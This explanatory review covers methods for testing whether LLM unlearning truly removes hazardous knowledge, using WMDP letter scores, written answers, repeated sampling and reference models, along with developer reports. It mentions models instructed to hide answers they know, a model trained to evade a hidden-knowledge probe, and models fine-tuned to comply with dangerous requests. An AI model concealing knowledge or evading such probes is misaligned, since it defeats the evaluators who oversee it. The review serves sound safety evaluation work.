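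ReVa, the researchers' own method, uses the same type of loss as RMU but a different target. The researchers gave an RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as the number of neurons in a particular stranger's brain. They averaged its hidden states at the point where it was about to refuse, then trained the model to produce a similar state on hazardous text. This made refusals last longer, but in a test with repeated rephrasings, the refusal rate still fell from 64.0% in the first round to 25.5% in the fifth.

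ReVa worked only after RMU or another method that scrambles internal representations. When ReVa followed BLUR, one such method, the model at first refused 64.3% of the questions and maintained its refusal on 63.0%. On the original Zephyr, the refusal rate stayed at about 2% and multiple-choice accuracy at about 65% after ReVa.

Testers sometimes add "I don't know" as a fifth option to distinguish ignorance from a wrong guess. Gu and colleagues show that an unlearned model may choose this option regardless of its wording. After unlearning with NPO, the second model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of the questions. When the researchers replaced that text with a remark about liking the weather in California, the model chose it on 71.1%. Before unlearning, the rates were 12.1% for "I don't know" and 2.4% for the weather remark.

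The NPO model was responding to the last position in the list. In a further test, the researchers placed the extra option at random positions, and NPO models then chose it about as often as chance would predict, whatever its wording. NPO training had lowered the probability of answering A to D, but not E.

### Training for flat letter scores

DF-MCQ goes further than these methods by making the letter scores themselves the target. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, designed it to remove facts about particular people. A language model writes 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person. Training then pushes the probabilities of the letters towards equality, using the loss

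$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\|\,\hat{P}(c)\big) = \sum_i \big(\log C - H_i\big)$$

Here $P_\theta(c \mid x_i)$ is the model's probability for letter $c$ on question $i$, $\hat{P}$ gives each of the $C$ letters a probability of $1/C$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The second form follows because $\hat{P}$ is uniform. $H_i$ is the entropy of the letter probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. A similar loss on questions about other people keeps those answers close to the original model's. The method can be applied without knowing which option is right.

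Sun and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with new five-option questions about the people to be forgotten. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, near the chance level of 20%, and entropy reached 1.61, the maximum for five options. They take this as a sign that the knowledge is gone. But the loss is a constant minus the entropy, so high entropy mainly shows that the training succeeded and carried over to new questions, and isn't independent evidence about what the model knows.

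High entropy also doesn't guarantee low accuracy. If a model gave the right letter a probability of 21% on every question and each of the other four 19.75%, its entropy would still round to 1.61, and letter scoring would give it 100%. DF-MCQ's accuracy of 18.9% rules this out, but a tester who looked only at entropy would miss such a case.

The written answers are better evidence, because the method never trains the model on refusals. When asked open questions about the forgotten people, the unlearned model said it had no information 92.7% of the time, while the original model never did. Sun and colleagues argue that removing the knowledge is the easiest way for the model to flatten its answers to so many questions. The refusals fit that explanation, but they were partly a result of tuning, since the researchers had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the person.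 The model could also have learned to treat the names as unfamiliar while keeping the facts.

Yes-or-no questions offer another check, in a format the training didn't use. When told it had to answer, the model agreed with 77.6% of the true statements about the forgotten people and with 58% to 75% of the false ones, depending on the set. There were only 23 true statements, so the difference may be due to chance and isn't clear evidence that the model still knew about these people.

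For comparison, Sun and colleagues tested WHP+, which trains a model on passages about other people with the forgotten person's name inserted. The resulting model gave fluent wrong answers, such as a birthplace in New York for an Italian historian, and agreed with every yes-or-no statement, true or false. It still scored 36.7% on the multiple-choice questions, well above chance, so for this method the multiple-choice questions revealed knowledge that the open questions did not.

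DF-MCQ had the opposite side effect, making the model worse at choosing letters for questions that it could still answer in writing. The researchers also asked about related facts that the model was supposed to keep, such as the location of the village where a person it was trained to forget was born. Multiple-choice accuracy on these facts fell from 76.7% to 63.2%, while the score for written answers rose slightly, from 59.6 to 60.5.

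## Judging whether knowledge is gone when the tests disagree

A developer who runs several of these tests on the same unlearned model may reach a different conclusion from each. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Zephyr 7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, using the first 100 WMDP questions in each subject. It used letter scoring, the stricter rule under which the right letter must beat every other token, and a check of whether the model's greedy reply gave the text of the right option. Under attempts to draw the removed knowledge back out, both methods appeared to have removed a little of it by letter scoring and much more by the stricter rule. In written answers, RMU still appeared to have removed some, but the NPO model tended to do better than the original.

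A developer choosing between the two methods might therefore call them equally good or reject NPO, depending on the rule. With 100 questions, each rate has a standard error of up to five points, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The poor result for NPO may not apply to every NPO model either. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave the biology questions, without their answer options, to another NPO version of Zephyr 7B, which wrote gibberish that revealed nothing.

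Letter scoring can also overstate what a model still knows. Feng and colleagues found that attempts to recover knowledge could bring the letter score most of the way back while written answers improved far less. The attempts may have restored only the skill of choosing letters, or given the model information it didn't have before. It's also possible that the model had the knowledge but couldn't put it into words.

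A separate experiment shows that a model can score higher without learning the facts being tested. Feng and colleagues generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other authors, although its training contained no information about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

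### Four combinations of letter scores and written answers

Suppose a tester has a letter score for an unlearned model and has also graded its written answers to the same questions, asked without options. Each score can be high or low, so there are four possible results. "High" and "low" are relative to a model that never learned the material, whose letter score may be well above 25%.

| | Few or no right answers in writing | Right answers in writing |
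|---|---|---|
| **Low letter score** | The knowledge may be gone. General damage, refusals or too few replies would look the same. | The knowledge remains, and unlearning has disrupted the choice of letters. |
| **High letter score** | The model can pick the answer but doesn't state it. It may be refusing, or using clues in the options. | The knowledge remains. |

The right-hand column is easy to interpret. If a model regularly writes the correct answer, and does so more often than a model that never learned it, a low score on another test can't show that the knowledge is gone. Reisizadeh and colleagues add that a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal the hazardous fact in its explanation. In a mild case from the DF-MCQ experiments, the model scored low when choosing a letter, but its written answers stayed intact, on facts it was supposed to keep.

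If a model often picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions but writes few correct answers, some knowledge usually remains. Examples are WHP+, which writes fluent false biographies, and a model trained only to refuse. A tester can check whether clues in the answer options explain the score by giving the model the options without the questions. If it does almost as well that way, the multiple-choice score is weak evidence that the model knows the facts.

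Developers hope for a low multiple-choice score and few correct written answers, but this result is the hardest to interpret because both the NPO model that wrote gibberish and a model with the knowledge cleanly removed would produce it. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to read the replies, ask harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, and check that the model can still match a letter to an answer stated in the prompt.

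These comparisons work better question by question than with totals. If a model's top-scoring letter is right on only about a quarter of the questions it answers correctly in writing, its letter choices have little to do with what it knows.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

A model that hides an answer and a model that lacks it can give the same wrong reply. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tried to tell them apart by reading the model's hidden states. The method adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

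Dingeto gives the model a question with its options and takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. On questions the model can answer, Dingeto averages the difference between the right option's hidden state and those of the wrong ones to get a direction. On a new question, the method treats the option whose hidden state lies furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

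When eight models followed instructions to hide answers they could otherwise give, the method recovered the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it still picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, so 25% would have been too low a baseline here too. Unlearning Gemma 2 9B with RMU lowered the recovery rate from 85% to 39%, close to the model's 35% baseline. A circuit-broken version of the same model had a 90% recovery rate, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' evidence that circuit breaking leaves knowledge in place.

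The result for RMU doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone. RMU scrambles hidden states on hazardous text, so a method that reads hidden states could fail even if the knowledge survives elsewhere in the parameters. Dingeto accepts that further training can bring some of it back. Dingeto also trained a model to evade the test, and its recovery rate fell to the baseline although it could still answer the questions. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but a low one, like a low letter score, could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the test failed to detect it.

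### What a score near 25% leaves open

Luck alone moves the score of a model that guesses. On the 1,273 biology questions, the range that covers 95% of guessing runs is

$$0.25 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1{,}273}} = 0.25 \pm 0.024$$

or 22.6% to 27.4%. The margin is 1.9 points for the computer security questions, 4.2 for the 408 chemistry questions and 8.5 for a sample of 100. The 29.3% that Li and colleagues reported for biology after unlearning lies outside the range, so pure guessing is an unlikely explanation for it.

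On a four-option test of 1,273 questions, a model that knows 85 answers and guesses the other 1,188 would get about 382 right on average, or 30%. A model that knows no answers but can rule out one wrong option on 60% of the questions would average the same score. Even a score of 25%, the average for pure guessing, doesn't show that a model knows nothing, because a model that knew 20 answers and guessed the rest would score that low about one time in six.

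The total also can't show which 85 answers the model knows. They might be scattered facts of little use, or they might cover most of one stage of an attack.

Asking each question four times, with the right answer under a different letter each time, helps to identify lucky guesses. Dingeto counts an answer as known only if the model picks it every time. If guesses are independent, a model has one chance in 256 of guessing right all four times, so about 5 of the 1,188 unknown answers would pass, in addition to the 85 known ones. A model that always picks the same letter would never pass. But clues in the wording move with the option, so a model that always picks the longest option would pass on every question where the longest option is right.

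### Asking for more than one reply

Many unlearning studies grade one greedy reply to each question, but chatbots usually sample their replies. If a model states a fact in a share $q$ of its replies, the chance that at least one of $m$ independent replies states it is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

If a model states a fact in 5% of its replies, a tester who samples 20 replies has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would need 59 replies to raise that chance to 95%. If the fact appears in none of 20 replies, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

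*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Llama 2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. Its greedy replies showed no remaining knowledge, but its sampled replies included correct answers. In another test, greedy decoding again suggested that the unlearning had worked, but an upper bound on the expected leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The true leakage may be lower. Greedy decoding doesn't always mislead, since for two of the methods in the study, the average sampled reply leaked about as much as the greedy one.

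Reisizadeh and colleagues sample 200 replies per question and estimate how likely a user who asks $k$ times is to see the fact at least once. If $c$ of $n$ replies state the fact, their estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 10 of 200 replies are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ = 20 replies is correct is 66%. This estimate uses all 200 replies, so it varies less than one made by drawing 20 and checking whether any is correct.

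On the biology questions without options, the RMU version of Zephyr 7B revealed almost nothing when the researchers kept sampling close to greedy. With unrestricted sampling, the judge's scores for its most revealing replies rose clearly as the number of replies grew. Top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*, had more influence than temperature. At a top-p of 0.2, often only one token is left, so raising the temperature changes little. A report that gives only the temperature may therefore omit the more important setting.

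The NPO model's letter accuracy stayed at 26% under every setting. When the researchers added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. However, Gu and colleagues' test with the California weather suggests that the option's wording may not have influenced this choice.

Counting the right answers to each question separately shows the pattern of leakage, which an average over many questions can hide. Suppose a model states the right answer in 5% of all its replies. It may do so 5% of the time on every question, and then 20 replies to each question would reveal about 64% of the facts. Or it may always state the answer to one question in twenty and never to the others, and then more replies would reveal nothing further.

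### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A model never trained on a hazardous subject could still answer some questions about it using general science and clues in the options, which is how O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could score about 40% on the biology questions. A developer who aims for the 25% expected from guessing may therefore choose a method that damages the model over one that removes only the hazardous knowledge.

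Written answers also need to be compared with those of a reference model that never learned the material, because a model that lacks a fact won't necessarily answer that it doesn't know. TOFU makes this easy, since researchers can train a second copy of a model on every invented author except those in the forget set. Hu and colleagues asked such a model for the birth date of an author it had never seen, and it confidently gave a wrong one. After unlearning, the RMU model still gave the correct date, the GradDiff model repeated one Cyrillic token about 60 times, and the DPO model refused. Only the models unlearned with NPO and with SHRED, Hu and colleagues' own method, gave the same sort of reply as the reference model.

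Nonsense can also have causes other than unlearning. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered medical models sometimes repeated one word over and over and sometimes wrote coherent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. The models were small, so larger ones might produce less nonsense.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU show that a reference model is essential when sampling repeatedly. The figures are the estimated share of facts that at least one reply reveals, using unrestricted sampling from versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

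| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The reference model, which was never trained on data about the authors, appears to reveal 62.2% of the facts about them in 128 replies. These must be lucky guesses and grading mistakes. NPO's 74.5% is only 12 points higher, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the knowledge survived.

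RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples replies during unlearning and trains the model against those that leak. They present its 4.1% rate as the best result. But a model that had lost the facts should guess them by chance about as often as the reference model does. A rate so far below the reference suggests that the model may have learned to avoid the right answers, which would require it to keep some trace of them.

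A reference model that never learned the facts also helps to interpret attempts to recover them. When Hu and colleagues tried to recover the removed facts, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.67 in the RMU model and 0.47 in the NPO model, but by only 0.05 in the reference model. Nearly all of the recovery in the unlearned models must therefore have come from something unlearning had left behind.

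For real hazardous knowledge, a true reference requires training a model from scratch on filtered data, which few researchers can afford. One cheaper substitute is the original model's score when it sees the options without the questions. This roughly shows how well it can do using clues in the options, but the score also includes some real knowledge. Another is the unlearned model's score on questions that the original model couldn't answer, which Dingeto uses as a baseline, though these questions may be harder than the rest.

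### What a full report would contain

Feng and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a table of how much information an unlearned model reveals in each format. They argue that a model hasn't truly unlearned information it can still produce in another format. They also want researchers to state how much information the test itself might have supplied. The measurements below would fill in such a table and explain most of the disagreements between its rows.

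| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Letter mass | The model would almost never reply with a letter. |
| Letter distribution: how often each letter wins | The model is stuck on one letter. |
| Share of valid replies, with refusals and nonsense counted separately | A low written score reflects format, refusal or damage. |
| Cloze score | The model has the knowledge but can't use the letters. |
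| Graded free replies, at least 20 per question | The model states the fact only some of the time. |

Letter mass and the letter distribution cost nothing extra, since the program that does the letter scoring already computes the probabilities. All the measurements are more useful for three models than for one: the original, the unlearned model and a reference that never learned the material. With invented figures, the cross-format table might look like this:

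| Format | Original | Unlearned | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 65% | 27% | 40% |
| Cloze scoring | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| Free response, one greedy reply | 45% | 3% | 4% |
| Free response, at least one of 20 replies | 68% | 29% | 15% |

The model still has some of the knowledge, and users who ask repeatedly would see it. Its cloze score is 7 points above the reference, and its score on repeated replies is 14 points above. Letter scoring or greedy replies alone would have made the unlearning look successful. The greedy replies match the reference almost exactly, but the letter score of 27% is 13 points below it, so the training has probably damaged the model's ability to choose options on this subject.

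Differences between scores need error margins too. If two models score 27% and 40% on 1,273 questions, the gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way, without accounting for both models having answered the same questions. On the 408 chemistry questions, the margin would be more than 6 points.

### Costs and risks of the fuller tests

Collecting twenty free replies from each of three models would produce 76,380 replies on the biology questions alone, or about 15 million tokens at 200 tokens per reply. That is practical for one finished model but not for a researcher comparing dozens of unlearning settings. The researcher could use letter scores to narrow the choice and run the full set of tests at the end, but choosing the settings with the lowest letter scores favours those that disrupt the choice of letters. Adding free replies to about 100 questions at the early stage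 would catch the worst cases.

Some questions don't work without their options, so the rows of a cross-format table should use only the questions that suit every format.

Grading mistakes matter more when a model answers each question many times. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong replies, it will accept at least one of 20 wrong replies 18% of the time, and at least one of 128 about 72% of the time. Grading the reference model the same way shows how large this effect is. People can also check the accepted replies, which are few if unlearning has worked. If all of 25,460 replies were wrong, a 1% error rate would leave about 255 to read.

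The grader must have the correct answers or know the subject, which is itself a risk. The WMDP questions and answers are already public and were chosen as safe proxies. But for a private test of more dangerous knowledge, a file of questions with model answers would be close to an instruction manual. The original model's replies are also hazardous, since twenty full explanations of each answer contain far more information than a letter. Evaluators can keep this material on restricted machines and publish only the counts, but then other researchers can't check the grading. Letter scoring produces no dangerous text, which is still a good reason to use it as a first test.

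### What researchers and developers report

Research papers still treat the WMDP letter score as the main evidence. Gu and colleagues tested written refusals carefully, but they say in their appendix that accuracy on WMDP "reflects whether the model has truly forgotten". *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and presents near-chance results as evidence that its method works.

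Among developers, Anthropic has published one of the clearest measurements of knowledge removal. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained models from scratch with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because it removes a third of the distance to 25%:

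$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The absolute change is small because the unfiltered model could answer only about 12% of the questions after correction for guessing. The filtered model could answer about 8%. If clues alone would have raised either model's score above 25%, the filter may have removed more than a third of the real knowledge. The researchers give each score a margin of ±0.4 points, but the standard error from sampling questions would be about 0.8 points even if they had used all 3,668, so their margin probably measures variation between runs. They report no free responses for the two models, so these results don't show how much less information the filtered model would give a user.

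Before then, developers had disclosed very little about filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some mentioned it, but none had described their methods, how much data they removed or how much the filtering changed the model's abilities. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

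OpenAI filtered some of this material from the training data of its open gpt-oss models, and its model card lists two multiple-choice biology tests and three with written answers. The company also tested versions trained to comply with dangerous requests, to see what an attacker could achieve. It concluded that the larger model stayed below its threshold for high biological risk, which doesn't establish that the knowledge is missing. In the long written answers, every version trained to comply seemed able to bring together information on all five stages of making a biological threat.

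The results differ noticeably by format. On multiple-choice tests, all the models in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score in virology and the 80th-percentile expert in practical laboratory knowledge. On two short-answer tests of laboratory problems, they all fell below the expert benchmarks. The tests used different questions and groups of experts, so the format may explain only part of the difference. Still, a company that had run only the multiple-choice tests would have reported a more capable model.

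OpenAI made one of the short-answer tests by removing the options from 108 questions in ProtocolQA, a set about faulty laboratory procedures, and described the result as harder and more realistic. It also checked its automated grader for the long answers against a biosecurity expert and revised the marking rules. Written tests still need outside review. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problem and retested all the models.

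Amazon relies more on established benchmarks. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and ProtocolQA as part of the case for releasing the model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists WMDP, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench for an earlier model, Nova Premier. Amazon uses these tests to show that a model falls short of a dangerous level of ability, not that specific knowledge is absent.

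Anthropic doesn't claim that its strongest models lack dangerous knowledge. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with additional safeguards on the public version. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that these safeguards are classifiers, which control what users receive but leave the knowledge in the model. Anthropic explains that filtering the training data would require it to train a separate model for each set of permitted knowledge, though its researchers have shown that dangerous knowledge can be confined to a removable part of a model's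 parameters.

Tests of these models have moved towards writing and practical use. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores between 0.79 and 1.00 for several models on long virology tasks. Anthropic has also run trials in which one group planned a hypothetical weapons project using only the internet, while another used the internet and a version of Claude without its safeguards. Such trials measure what a person gains from a model, which no way of scoring multiple-choice answers can do, but they take days and can cover only a few tasks.

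Public institutes have contributed to the criticism of these tests. The study by Feng and colleagues has eight authors, three of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its cross-format table is more demanding than anything the developers above have published as evidence of removal. To fill in that table for its filtering experiment, Anthropic would have had to ask the same two models the same questions without the answer options.
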